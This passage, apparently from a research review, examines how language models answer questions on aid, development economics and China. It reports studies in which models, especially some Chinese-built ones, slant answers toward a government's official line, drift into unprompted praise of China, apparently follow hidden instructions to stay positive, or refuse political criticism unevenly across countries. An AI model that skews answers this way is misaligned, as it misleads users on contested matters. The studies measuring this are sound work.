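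Models tend to cite famous work. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) tested ten models and found that the median citation count of the real papers they cited ranged from 359 to 1,132 across models, compared with a usual median of 50 to 100 in those fields. This could help explain why younger African critics of aid are missing, but it is a poor explanation for Rodney's absence, since his book is a classic.

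Market-side critics of aid may be missing from the models' answers too. The best known are Peter Bauer, who argued from the 1950s onward that aid enlarges governments and politicises economic life, and William Easterly, who says that planners in rich countries have neither the knowledge nor the incentives to develop poor ones. McKenna and Tshuma don't mention either of them, so we can't tell from their study whether the models did. But they do report that no answer included the question of whether the aid system can bring about development at all, which both Bauer and Amin raised.

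Moyo is also one of the market-side critics. In *Dead Aid*, which she dedicated to Bauer, she mostly argues that aid encourages corruption and dependence, and that African governments should replace it with bonds, trade and foreign investment, although McKenna and Tshuma describe her key argument as linking aid to colonialism and neocolonialism.

The answers seem to leave out radical critics on both sides, which doesn't amount to a lean toward state-led or market-led development. The checklist is also hard to classify as either, because infrastructure and schooling are on Williamson's list of Washington Consensus reforms, but East Asian planners also spent heavily on both. Grok's suggestions included special economic zones, which are a tool of industrial policy.

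### Measuring what an answer leaves out

Researchers could measure omission better with a checklist of views. For a question about the future of aid to Africa, the list might be:

- Aid should pay for things with proven results, such as vaccines and bed nets.
- Aid raises growth where economic policies are good.
- A large increase in aid could free poor countries from a poverty trap, as the American economist Jeffrey Sachs argues.
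- Aid makes governments bigger and less accountable, so it should shrink or end (Bauer and Moyo).
- Aid keeps African economies dependent on richer ones (Amin).
- Donors should leave African governments free to direct industry, as East Asian governments did. The Malawian economist Thandika Mkandawire defended the idea that African states could do this.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the basic formula. If *R* is the set of views on the list and *M* is the set of views in the model's answer, then

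coverage = (number of views in both *M* and *R*) / (number of views in *R*)

An answer that includes only the first two views has a coverage of 2/6, or 0.33. A model could raise its coverage by listing every view it can generate, including ones that nobody serious holds, so the paper also recommends checking validity. One way to do this is to divide the same numerator by the number of views in *M*. An answer with all six views and six unsupported ones would have a coverage of 1 but a validity of 0.5.

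*Beyond Factual Accuracy* (2026) found that models were fairly good at including the perspectives a question asked for but bad at leaving out others. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) adds that coverage always improves as an answer includes more perspectives, even though longer answers are harder to read and one group's view may put off another group. A fair comparison between models would therefore keep answers roughly the same length.

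The list still depends on who writes it, and McKenna and Tshuma would choose different names from Bauer's admirers. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) instead collected viewpoints from the public for *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*. They had 1,208 Americans write down their views on some of 60 questions, vote on one another's statements, and rate how well eight models' answers represented their views. An algorithm grouped people who voted alike, and each group counted as one viewpoint. An answer covered a viewpoint if the group's average rating was at least 4 out of 5.

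The models covered between 35 and 41 per cent of the viewpoints on average. Together, the eight models covered only 69 per cent. The researchers also calculated a score that weights each viewpoint by how many people hold it. On gun control, for example, they found six viewpoints, one of them held by 61 per cent of participants. An answer that covered this view and one held by 5 per cent would score 0.33 without weights and 0.66 with them.

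For questions about Africa, the result would depend heavily on who takes part. Few Americans would volunteer Amin's view, while a sample of people in Dakar or Dar es Salaam might produce it often. The number of people who hold a view is also a poor guide to whether it is right, so on factual questions the weights should depend partly on the evidence. (How to set this due weight is a larger question.)

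*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* divides people's written answers into individual claims and checks how many of them a model covers. This method would help detect Rodney's argument that colonial rule drained wealth from Africa, even when a model doesn't name him. In the paper, models also covered fewer views after a user had revealed their own, so a student who says she admires Moyo might get a narrower answer than one who gives no opinion.

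In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) studied whose knowledge models draw on. They had 27 systems write about 155 topics, many of them historical events and public figures from 12 countries, including Ethiopia. They then broke the 1.7 million answers into 70 million claims and compared some of these with Wikipedia. The answers reflected the English Wikipedia significantly more than the local-language one for five of eight countries, and the reverse was true for none.

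That supports part of McKenna and Tshuma's case. But Wright and colleagues mostly limited the comparison to languages with very active Wikipedias, which excludes Amharic, and English prompts would tend to favour English sources. They also found that the models' claims about Ethiopian topics were more varied than those about most other countries. Giving the models web pages to draw on made their claims substantially more varied. Even so, the top 40 Google results were at least 18.7 per cent more varied than the answers of GPT-5, the best system in the study.

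### Does aid raise growth?

A reference list would also need to record how much evidence supports each view. Whether aid raises economic growth is one of the most disputed questions on the list. Donors often give more to countries in trouble, so aid and slow growth can occur together even if the aid is helping.

Burnside and Dollar (2000), in *Aid, Policies, and Growth*, offered an influential answer, that aid raises growth in countries with good policies and does little elsewhere. Their calculation includes aid as a percentage of GDP and also aid multiplied by an index of policy. Leaving out the other variables, it looks like this:

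growth = −0.02 × aid + 0.19 × (aid × policy) + …

In a country with a policy score of 2, extra aid worth 1% of GDP would be associated with about 0.36 percentage points more growth a year (−0.02 + 0.19 × 2). In a country with a score of 0, aid would make almost no difference. Countries score higher if they have balanced budgets, low inflation and openness to trade, so the finding supported both foreign aid and much of the Washington Consensus.

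Easterly, Levine and Roodman repeated the calculation with more data in *New Data, New Doubts* (2003), published in the *American Economic Review* in 2004. They added four years and filled in missing figures, which increased the sample from 275 observations in 56 countries to 356 in 62. They kept the same variables so that any change would come from the data. The estimate fell from 0.19 to −0.15 and was no longer distinguishable from zero. Adding the missing countries for the original years was enough to remove the effect.

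Easterly and colleagues state that their paper "does not argue that aid is ineffective", so a model that cites it as proof that aid fails misrepresents it. Burnside and Dollar's later paper, subtitled *Revisiting the Evidence*, used data from the 1990s and found that aid worked better in countries with better institutions. Their original result, however, is too fragile for a model to present as established.

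Other economists have tried to settle the matter by combining all the studies. Doucouliagos and Paldam (2014), in *Finally a breakthrough?*, collected 1,777 estimates from 141 studies. They converted each to a partial correlation, which measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, how closely aid and growth move together after accounting for other variables. The average was 0.066.

They suspected that researchers had been reluctant to publish negative results. If so, imprecise studies should show larger effects than precise ones, because an imprecise study needs a large estimate to look convincing. They fitted a line relating each estimate to its standard error and used it to estimate that a perfectly precise study would find an effect of 0.031, which they consider too small to matter. But when they accounted for the similarity of estimates from the same paper, the test for this bias was not statistically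 significant at the usual level.

Mekasha and Tarp (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Aid Effectiveness*, used almost the same data and found an average of 0.058, with no sign of publication bias. They also objected to how Doucouliagos and Paldam divided the literature into periods. One paper by Rajan and Subramanian supplied 138 of the 276 estimates from 2008, so moving that year from one period to another changed the results considerably.

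The two teams' results are closer than they sound. Squaring a partial correlation gives the share of the variation in growth, after controlling for other variables, that aid accounts for. That share is about 0.3 per cent on Mekasha and Tarp's figure and 0.1 per cent on the lower one. In *The robust result in meta-analysis of aid effectiveness* (2011), Doucouliagos and Paldam had already argued that both teams' results showed aid to be of little importance for growth. However, neither figure measures how much growth an extra dollar of aid produces, so aid could still bring a worthwhile return while explaining little of the variation.

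Quasi-experiments, which use changes in aid unrelated to a country's prospects, haven't ended the dispute either. Galiani, Knack and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Aid on Growth*, studied 35 countries whose aid fell sharply after their incomes rose past a ceiling for cheap World Bank loans. They estimated that extra aid equal to 1% of national income raises annual growth by about 0.35 percentage points. But countries reach the ceiling because they have been growing, and their growth might have slowed even without the cut in aid. Dreher and Langlotz (2020), in *Aid and Growth*, used changes in donor countries' politics instead and found no significant effect of aid on growth in 96 recipient countries.

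A careful answer would therefore be that aid probably has a small average effect on growth, and that economists disagree about whether the effect is large enough to matter. Both "aid works" and "aid has failed" overstate this evidence.

### Health aid and the cuts of 2025

Much aid isn't meant to raise growth, and the evidence that health aid works is much stronger than the evidence that aid raises growth. In a 2018 review of randomised trials, Pryce, Richardson and Lengeler found that insecticide-treated bed nets reduce child deaths from all causes by about 17 per cent. *HIV Development Assistance and Adult Mortality in Africa* (Bendavid, Holmes and colleagues, 2012) studied PEPFAR, the American programme that pays for HIV treatment. Between 2004 and 2008, the odds of an adult dying were about 16 per cent lower in the African countries PEPFAR concentrated on than in others. That comparison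 wasn't randomised, but there is no serious doubt that the drugs work.

The United States cancelled most of its aid programmes in early 2025 and closed its aid agency, USAID, that July. Cavalcanti and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet*, estimated that USAID's work had prevented about 92 million deaths between 2001 and 2021, or 4.4 million a year. They also estimated that the cuts could cause 14 million additional deaths by 2030. Kenny and Sandefur (2025), of the Center for Global Development, an American think tank, estimated that all American aid was saving about 3.3 million lives a year.

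Neither team counted deaths directly. Cavalcanti and colleagues compared countries that received more USAID money with countries that received less, so their study has some of the same problems as the growth studies. Their forecast also assumes that the cuts last and that others don't replace the money. There is good evidence that large, sudden cuts to HIV and malaria programmes cause deaths, but a model should present the figure of 14 million deaths as a projection.

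These results address only part of the critics' case. Bauer objected that aid does lasting damage to politics and institutions, and a programme can keep people alive while the recipient government becomes less accountable. Equally, the weak evidence on aid and growth is the wrong evidence to use in arguing that donors should stop buying HIV drugs.

### Chinese loans and the "debt trap"

The Indian strategist Brahma Chellaney popularised the phrase "debt-trap diplomacy" in 2017. The phrase refers to the claim that China lends poor countries more than they can repay so that it can take over assets or demand political favours. The usual example is Hambantota in Sri Lanka, where a Chinese company took a 99-year lease on a port that Chinese loans had helped to build.

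Brautigam and Rithmire (2021) reply in *The Chinese "Debt Trap" Is a Myth* that the port was Sri Lanka's own idea and that Canadian and Danish firms had studied its feasibility. The Chinese company paid about 1.1 billion dollars for the lease. Sri Lanka used the money to strengthen its foreign reserves and still owed the original loans. Its larger problem was its debt to other lenders, particularly bondholders. In *Debt Relief with Chinese Characteristics*, Acker, Brautigam and Huang (2020) found no cases in Africa in which China had seized assets after a country failed to pay.

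The evidence for a deliberate plan to seize assets is therefore weak, but other criticisms of the loans have better support. *How China Lends* (Gelpern, Horn and colleagues, 2021) examines 100 Chinese loan contracts with 24 countries. Many bound the borrower to secrecy or gave the lender a claim on money in special bank accounts. Nearly three quarters excluded the debt from joint restructuring with other governments. *China's Overseas Lending* (Horn, Reinhart and Trebesch, 2021) estimates that about half of China's loans to developing countries were missing from the main international debt statistics.

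Such terms can make a crisis harder to resolve even if no one planned it. The scale of Chinese lending differs greatly by country. The British campaign group Debt Justice calculated in 2022 that African governments owed 12 per cent of their external debt to Chinese lenders and 35 per cent to Western private lenders. China's share was much higher in Zambia, which defaulted in 2020.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes a pattern of activity inside Qwen3-8B, a Chinese-built model, that the researchers linked to text about Chinese lending and the claim that it traps countries in debt. When they strengthened this pattern and asked the model what was on its mind, it wrote that the Belt and Road had helped many countries build infrastructure and promote trade. This is a single reply under artificial conditions, so it can't show what the model would tell a user who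 asked about Zambia's debt.

Studies have linked Chinese aid projects to both faster economic growth and more local corruption. *Aid, China, and Growth* (Dreher, Fuchs and colleagues, 2021) estimated that one additional Chinese aid project raised a recipient country's growth by 0.41 to 1.49 percentage points two years later. *Chinese Aid and Local Corruption* (Isaksson and Kotsadam, 2018) found more corruption around active Chinese project sites in Africa, but no such increase around World Bank projects.

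The growth estimate relies on changes in Chinese steel production, which affect how much China builds abroad. Dreher and Langlotz used a similar method and found no effect of bilateral aid on growth. Together, the two results are only weak evidence that Chinese aid works better, because the studies cover different years and kinds of aid, and a coincidence can look like an effect when a method depends on a few national trends. A model that reports only one of the studies would mislead readers about how the donors compare.

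## Where do the differences between developers and between languages come from?

Models describe China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English, and Chinese-built models side with Beijing more often than American-built ones do. One possible cause is the training text, because the Chinese state writes or shapes much of what appears in Chinese. The other is regulation, because Chinese developers must tune their models to pass political tests before releasing them to the public in China. The evidence suggests that training text explains much of the difference between languages, and that regulation explains much of the difference between developers on politically sensitive subjects. There is far less evidence on economic policy, which the Chinese rules barely cover.

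### Scripted news in the training data

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched pretraining data for writing by the Chinese state. They used 530,694 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They compared these with the roughly 189 million Chinese web pages in CulturaX, a public dataset, and counted a match when two documents shared many five-word sequences.

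About 3.1 million of the Chinese-language pages, or 1.64 per cent, matched state-coordinated writing. That is about 41 times the number of pages from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Only 12 per cent of the matches came from a known government or news site, so a developer that excluded those sites would still collect most of the matching pages. Among pages that mention political leaders and institutions, between 3 and 24 per cent matched. The keywords used to find these pages include "economy" together with "society" or "development", so state-coordinated writing appears to be at least twice as common in Chinese text on economic development as in Chinese text generally.

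OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so the researchers tested five of the companies' models for memorised text. They gave the models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of the state-coordinated articles. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. This material was therefore probably in the models' training data, but the test can't show whether it changed the opinions they express.

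### Training a model on the scripts

To find out, Waight and colleagues further trained three copies of Meta's Llama 2 13B, whose original training data contained very little Chinese. They trained one on scripted news, one on other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, and one on ordinary Chinese web pages. All three then had the same instruction tuning in English. The researchers asked each copy 144 questions about China's leaders, institutions and political system, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to the government than the answer from a copy with no added Chinese text.

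After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the first version gave the more favourable answer almost 80 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no change. After 64,000 articles, its answer in Chinese was that China was not an autocracy, citing "people's democracy". The answer from the version trained on 64,000 ordinary web pages was still that China was an autocracy.

The three versions differed only in their training text, so that text must have caused the differences in their answers. Ordinary web pages also made answers more favourable, though less than the scripts did. So some of the shift comes from Chinese text in general, which people write under censorship. The effect was strongest in Chinese and carried over most to Japanese, which shares many characters with Chinese.

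The experiment probably exaggerates the influence of scripted news on a commercial model. Llama was trained on the scripts at the end of its pretraining, and models tend to retain text from late in training better than the same text scattered among trillions of other words. The 80 per cent figure is also a share of comparisons, so it measures how often the answers became more favourable but not by how much.

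None of the questions was about economic policy. A model trained on scripted reports about Chinese industry might generate praise for China's subsidies but arguments against the same subsidies in Vietnam. The researchers' method could test this by training a model on scripted articles about industry and then asking it about other countries' subsidies.

### The same question in Chinese and English

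Waight and colleagues then put the same political questions to commercial models in both languages. They translated the answers so that the judges couldn't tell the original language. Nine research assistants found GPT-3.5's Chinese answer more favourable to China 75.3 per cent of the time. On questions that weren't about China, they chose the Chinese answer 52.8 per cent of the time, close to chance. With models as judges, the figure was 84 per cent for GPT-4o and 88 per cent for Claude Opus. Questions that real users had asked about Xi or the Communist Party gave similar results.

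OpenAI and Anthropic don't submit their models to Chinese regulators, so Chinese rules can't directly explain why these models answer differently in Chinese. The companies' own tuning might explain it, if they do less of it in Chinese. A question in Chinese also suggests that the asker is Chinese, and models adjust their political answers to cues about who is asking, as Törnberg and Schimmel found with American party labels. But a model can learn what Chinese readers expect only from its training text, so this may be another way that text affects the answers.

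The researchers also checked whether the pattern extends beyond China. They chose 37 countries, such as Vietnam, Turkmenistan and Norway, that are each home to at least 70 per cent of the speakers of their national language. They asked the models about 134 questions on each country, in that language and in English. Where the press was less free, the models were more favourable to the government in the local language than in English. In the countries with the freest press, the models' answers were similar in both languages or slightly more critical in the local one.

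The link with local press freedom is a correlation, and countries with a controlled press differ from others in many ways. The researchers ruled out one alternative explanation, that models describe every government more favorably in some languages. When they asked about the United States and China in the same 37 languages, the link did not appear. In Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, they write that they have no evidence that governments deliberately tried to influence models in the past.

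### Newer models

The published results come from older models, so the team repeated the work on nine newer ones, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. In its online *Model Audit*, all nine were more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. In the project's *Cross-National Audit*, the link with press freedom also holds for newer models.

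DeepSeek V4 Pro had a small gap between languages. Its Chinese answer was more favourable in only 59 per cent of comparisons, because its English answers already supported Beijing. For instance, they described China's political system as "whole-process people's democracy". Anyone who measured bias only by this gap would mistake this model for one of the least biased.

The project's *Cross-Model Audit* deals with this by placing all 18 combinations of model and language on one scale. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, a method for ranking players who have not all met one another. Each combination gets a score *s*, and the probability that judges find A's answer more favourable to China than B's is

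exp(*s*ₐ) / (exp(*s*ₐ) + exp(*s*ᵦ))

DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked first in both languages. Compared with an average model, it would give the more favourable answer about 40 times out of 41.

These audits leave out every question that a model refused in either language. That removes 22.5 per cent of the questions for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 23.8 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the refused questions may well be the most sensitive ones.

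### What Chinese rules require

China's main rules are the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which apply to services for the public in mainland China. Article 4 requires these services to uphold the "Core Socialist Values" and bans content that incites the overthrow of the socialist system, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Article 17 requires a service that could influence public opinion to undergo a security assessment and file its algorithms with the authorities.

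A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, supports the filing process and sets numerical targets. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), as the standard is titled, took effect that November. Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and MiniMax were among the organisations that drafted it. It lists 31 risks, eight of them under violations of socialist values, and requires each developer to do the following:

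- keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, with 50 or more on each political risk
- ensure that at least 90 per cent of sampled answers contain none of the 31 risks
- keep 500 further questions that the model must refuse, and 500 that it must not refuse

The questions a model must not refuse have to include some about "China's system" and the country's image, history and culture. A developer therefore can't pass by making its model refuse to discuss these subjects. The model has to answer acceptably, so the developer has a reason to tune it to answer favourably.

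Neither document has a provision on economic policy. The Measures and the standard's list of risks do not cover planning, public ownership, subsidies, trade or foreign aid. Their economic items concern companies' conduct, such as unfair competition and the theft of trade secrets.

The closest provision is the ban on inciting the overthrow of the socialist system. China's constitution bases that system on public ownership, so a cautious developer might apply the ban to a call to privatise every state firm. But the constitution also commits the country to a "socialist market economy", and industrial policy has been open to debate. In 2016 the Peking University economist Zhang Weiying argued in a public debate with his colleague Justin Lin that the government should abolish industrial policy.

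The ban on harming the nation's image is more likely to affect answers about development. A developer could reasonably worry that an answer blaming Chinese loans for Zambia's debt crisis breaks this rule, but would have no such worry about one criticising South Korean planning. If so, the rules would push models toward praising China's own policies without affecting what they say for or against state-led development in general.

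### Refusals

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese-built and five American-built models, in 100 separate conversations each for most models. The questions covered protests, dissidents and other subjects that the Chinese government is known to censor, as well as 30 less sensitive topics. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek 36 per cent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. The American-built models refused between 0 and 2.8 per cent of the time.

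Chinese-built models also gave more answers that were completely wrong. One described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

Pan and Xu offer three reasons to think regulation matters. First, models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this gap was much smaller than the difference between Chinese-built and American-built models, which suggests that Chinese training text isn't the main cause. Second, the difference between the two groups of models shrank on less sensitive topics. Third, the tested version of ChatGLM, which refused least of the four Chinese-built models, was released before the Interim Measures took effect.

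The second reason is weaker than it looks. Pan and Xu checked that Baidu, China's censored search engine, had information on the less sensitive topics. But Chinese training text on those topics is also plentiful, so the gap might have shrunk under either explanation. The third reason rests on a single model, and Pan and Xu note that its academic origins may explain its openness. They say their study doesn't establish that regulation caused the refusals.

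Their results are still compatible with those of Waight and colleagues, because one team measured refusals and the other measured the tone of answers. A model learns to refuse mostly from tuning, but the tone of its answers can come from any stage of training.

### Answers that turn to China

*Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), by the Bratislava think tank CEIAS, examined how Chinese-built models answer questions that aren't about China. In April 2026, CEIAS asked four of these models the same 40 questions about each of 37 countries and territories, on topics ranging from food and the economy to elections and human rights. Claude then scored each answer from 0 to 3 according to how far unnecessary material about China had displaced discussion of the country or territory in the question.

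When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi K2.5 mentioned Australia and then moved on to China's peaceful development under the Communist Party. Excluding Taiwan, 551 of the 5,760 English answers scored 2 or 3, meaning that much or all of the answer had shifted to China. The table gives the share of such answers on the ten most sensitive topics.

| Model | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
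| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |

The models' answers varied with the topic but not with a country's relations with Beijing. All four models answered normally on most economic and technological topics, as they did on food and geography. This fits the rules, which cover political risks but not economic policy.

The scores measure only whether answers bring up China unprompted, so an answer about Ethiopia's economy that praised state planning throughout without bringing up China would score 0. The result therefore doesn't show that the economic answers were balanced.

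Training text alone doesn't easily explain official phrases in an answer about Australia, since little that people write about Australia contains them. Tuning is a more plausible explanation, but the experiment can't confirm it. CEIAS reached the models through OpenRouter, which passes questions to various hosting companies, some of which may add hidden instructions or use altered versions of the models. It also asked each question only once per language. GLM's jump from 8 to 62 per cent could have occurred because its developer tuned it mainly in Chinese, because Chinese text makes the official phrases more likely, or both.

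### Positive framing

In *Guided Intelligence*, a China Media Project report, Colville, Yang and colleagues looked for what they call "soft propaganda", in which a model plays down criticism and emphasises achievements. This is harder to notice than refusals or slogans. They tested models from ten companies, some Chinese and some foreign companies that had built on Chinese models, and found official framing in all of them.

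The differences between languages followed no regular pattern. Qwen2.5 listed criticisms of China's international reputation in English, Malay and Vietnamese, but not in Thai or Hindi. The newer Qwen3 defended the government's conduct in Xinjiang in English, but cited Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch in Thai and Hindi. Qwen3's answers look more like the result of tuning aimed at English-speaking readers than of training text alone. Western reporting on Xinjiang is abundant in English, so training text alone should have made the English answers some of the most critical.

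CEIAS describes an earlier China Media Project investigation in which Qwen3 produced the instructions it seemed to follow. For questions about China, they included "Keep the answer positive and constructive" and "Focus on China's achievements and contributions to the world". For questions about the United States, Kenya and Belgium, the instructions were to give neutral and objective answers. A model can invent such instructions when asked for them, so they are only suggestive evidence. If they are real, Qwen3 would describe China's railway loans to Kenya more positively than comparable loans from Japan.

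Colville and colleagues also tested Kimi K2 with and without web access. Without it, the model repeated official positions on Taiwan's democracy and on religious freedom. With it, the model gave balanced answers on both, using sources such as Human Rights Watch, but cut off some other answers partway through. The study is qualitative, with three attempts per question, so it can show that positive framing occurs but not how often.

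Colville and colleagues reprint 15 sample test questions that they attribute to the committee behind the Chinese standard. The questions cover subjects including protests, foreign media, Taiwan and the South China Sea, but none is about economic policy.

### Why developer origin can't separate the causes

If a Chinese-built model writes more favorably about the Belt and Road Initiative than an American-built one, its developer may have trained it on more Chinese text or tuned it to pass the filing tests. Comparing the two models' output would not show which explanation is right.

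The two causes also overlap, because the Chinese rules apply to training text as well. A model trained on text without critical accounts of Tibet, for example, needs less tuning to avoid producing them. The standard bars developers from using any source in which more than 5 per cent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", and requires them to balance foreign material with domestic material. Pan and Xu quote a report by the Chinese internet regulator that BaiChuan stopped using "questionable data sources" after a 2025 campaign.

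To separate the effects of training text and tuning, researchers must change one and keep the other fixed. Waight and colleagues changed the text, using Llama. Bladon compared the same model before and after the tuning that follows pretraining, and traced geopolitical bias to that stage. American-built models answering in Chinese also help separate the two effects, since they learn from Chinese text but don't have to pass Chinese tests.

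That last comparison is the most useful for economic subjects. In Lim and Röttger's study, texts on China's technological self-reliance and role in aid varied with the prompt language but hardly with the developer's country. GPT-4o mini and Llama also showed this change, so Chinese tuning rules can't explain it. Chinese-language training text is the better explanation for these two subjects, though translation may account for part of the change.

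### Pressures on American developers

American developers don't have to pass a political test before they release a model, although a 2025 executive order sets neutrality conditions for models that federal agencies buy. They do intervene in their models' politics for their own reasons. Waight and colleagues mention that xAI acknowledged a change that had steered Grok toward a political topic, and that Google suspended Gemini's generation of images of people after users publicised historically inaccurate ones.

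Foreign speech laws may influence American-built models too. Osmonbekov (2026), in a Fortune article, describes a test by the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's decisions. The Board asked ten models, most of them American-built, for political criticism such as protest flyers. On average, the models refused 34 per cent of requests about five countries with restrictive speech laws, including China and Saudi Arabia, and 14 per cent of those about five freer countries.

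The Board ran the test from Australia, where those laws don't apply. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi and wrote all five against Donald Trump. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast didn't refuse any requests. So a refusal to criticise Xi doesn't prove that a developer answers to the Chinese government, and companies under the same American laws can make very different choices.

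Powerful institutions also produce English text. Waight and colleagues suggest that any institution can influence models by publishing a great deal in consistent wording, especially in a language that is scarce in training data and that few other countries use. The World Bank and the IMF publish in this way, putting thousands of similarly worded reports online for free. This could help explain why, when McKenna and Tshuma asked American-built models how Africa can develop, the models gave a checklist so close to the Bank's. However, English is the most plentiful language in most training data, so any single institution's influence should be weaker in English. Nobody seems to have counted how much of the text on development comes from the Bank.

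## What do models recommend when asked to decide on an economic policy?

In *Left Leaning Models*, Chupilkin (2025) put language models in the position of a minister who must approve or reject a policy by weighing its effects, such as faster growth against more debt. The models' approval depended most on unemployment and least on growth, and he concluded that they lean left. But much of that ranking comes from the numbers he chose for the scenarios, and his revision of the paper reversed the result on growth. The experiment also doesn't test a choice between state-led and market-led development.

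### How a conjoint experiment works

In a conjoint experiment, researchers describe a whole scenario, change several of its features at once, and estimate from many decisions how much each feature affects the decisions. Political scientists took up the method after a 2014 paper by Jens Hainmueller and colleagues and often use it to study how voters choose between candidates.

In Chupilkin's version, the model plays a minister or central bank governor of "Country X". It receives one of five proposals: a fiscal stimulus, an interest-rate decision, a trade liberalisation package, a tax reform or a regulatory reform. Each proposal comes with staff projections of seven outcomes over the next two years, and each outcome takes one of two values. The model replies with a single number from 0 (definitely reject) to 100 (definitely adopt). There are 2⁷ = 128 possible sets of projections for each proposal,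 or 640 scenarios in total. GPT-4o mini rated each scenario 100 times, producing 64,000 scores.

A regression then estimates the weight *b* of each outcome:

score = *c* + *b*₁ × growth + *b*₂ × inequality + … + *b*₇ × financial risk

Each outcome equals 1 at its higher value and 0 at its lower one, and the constant *c* differs by proposal. Because every combination appears equally often, an outcome's weight is the average score when that outcome is high minus the average score when it is low. Scenarios with high unemployment scored 53 on average and those with low unemployment scored 69, so the weight of unemployment is about −16.

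| Projected outcome | The two values | Effect of the higher value on approval |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | a higher or a lower rate | −15.9 |
| Environmental harm | emissions and pollution rise or fall | −14.5 |
| Inequality | the Gini coefficient rises or falls by 2 points | −14.3 |
| Financial risk | bank stress becomes likelier, or the system stays stable | −12.7 |
| Public debt | 90% of GDP or below 60% | −9.0 |
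| Inflation | 5% or near 2% | −7.1 |
| Growth | 2 points or 0.5 points above the IMF forecast | +2.9 |

(The Gini coefficient measures income inequality, here on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same income, to 100.)

Simply adding up the weights predicts GPT-4o mini's scores well. Starting from its average score of 61.4, this gives 99.6 for the best possible set of projections and 23.2 for the worst. The actual averages were 99.3 and 25.9.

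### Trade liberalisation had the highest approval

GPT-4o mini gave the trade package an average of 64.5, ahead of regulatory reform (63.1), the stimulus (61.1), tax reform (60.3) and the interest-rate decision (58.1). All five came with the same 128 sets of projections, so the order must come from the description of the proposal or from the office the model was told it held.

This is the closest the experiment comes to testing a choice between state and market, and the result slightly favors the market. The evidence is weak because there was no package that raised tariffs to compare with the one that lowered them. Three of the other proposals don't specify a direction: the tax bill "changes" rates, the regulatory package "revises" rules, and the central bank's decision could be a rise or a cut.

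Average ratings also need careful interpretation. GPT-4o mini sometimes gave a score of 100 but never gave one below 10, which Chupilkin takes as a sign of some bias toward optimism. The difference between two scores from the same model is therefore safer to interpret than either score alone.

### Do the weights lean left?

An outcome's weight depends on the gap between the two values being compared. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) defines the quantity that a conjoint experiment estimates as the average effect of one value of a feature compared with another. The weight of −14.3 therefore reflects a four-point difference in the Gini coefficient, which seldom changes that much in two years, and the weight of +2.9 reflects a difference of only 1.5 percentage points in growth.

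If the response is linear, one percentage point of growth is worth 2.9 / 1.5, or about 2 points of approval. If the projections had been 5.5 and 0.5 points above the forecast, a difference of 5, growth would have had a weight of about 9.8 and moved from last place to fifth, above public debt and inflation. If the Gini coefficient had also differed by one point instead of four, the weight of inequality would have dropped from 14.3 to about 3.6, putting it last. The model's priorities would be the same, but its results would look like those of someone who puts growth well ahead of equality.

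Five points is a large difference for a rich country's next budget, but not in the study of development, which usually compares East Asia's fastest decades with stagnation elsewhere. The two-year horizon also makes growth look unimportant, because an extra 1.5 points of growth a year makes an economy only about 3 per cent larger after two years, compared with more than 40 per cent after 25.

Growth was also above the forecast in both conditions, so neither tested a policy that would slow the economy. In his December 2025 revision of *Left Leaning Models*, Chupilkin found that most models strongly preferred high growth, low unemployment and low inequality to low inflation and low public debt. He also found signs of loss aversion, meaning that a loss counts for more than an equal gain. The response is therefore not strictly linear, and the arithmetic above shows only how sensitive the ranking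 is. A projected fall in growth might well have outweighed several of the other outcomes.

The high weight on unemployment remained after the revision, but it is hard to call left-wing. Supporters of free markets argue for flexible labour laws by saying they create jobs, and Park Chung Hee's planners wanted factory jobs as much as trade unions did. The low weights on debt and inflation are better evidence for Chupilkin's reading, since fiscal discipline is first on Williamson's list of reforms and the World Bank partly credited low inflation for East Asia's growth. Even this evidence is limited, because the ranking compares a 3-point difference in inflation with a 4-point difference in the Gini coefficient, and there is no neutral way to equate the two.

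Chupilkin repeated the stimulus scenario with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Unemployment had the largest weight for all of them, from −12.1 for Haiku to −41.7 for Sonnet. In the regression, Sonnet's average score was about 69 when projected unemployment was low and 28 when it was high, so high unemployment was almost enough by itself to rule out the stimulus. But governments adopt a stimulus mainly to reduce unemployment, so any competent economist would also hesitate to approve one that failed to do so. The agreement between models might not extend to other policies, since GPT-4o mini's weights changed with the proposal. On the trade package, inequality had a slightly larger weight (−14.6) than unemployment (−13.7), and inflation had more than twice as much weight in the interest-rate decision as in any other.

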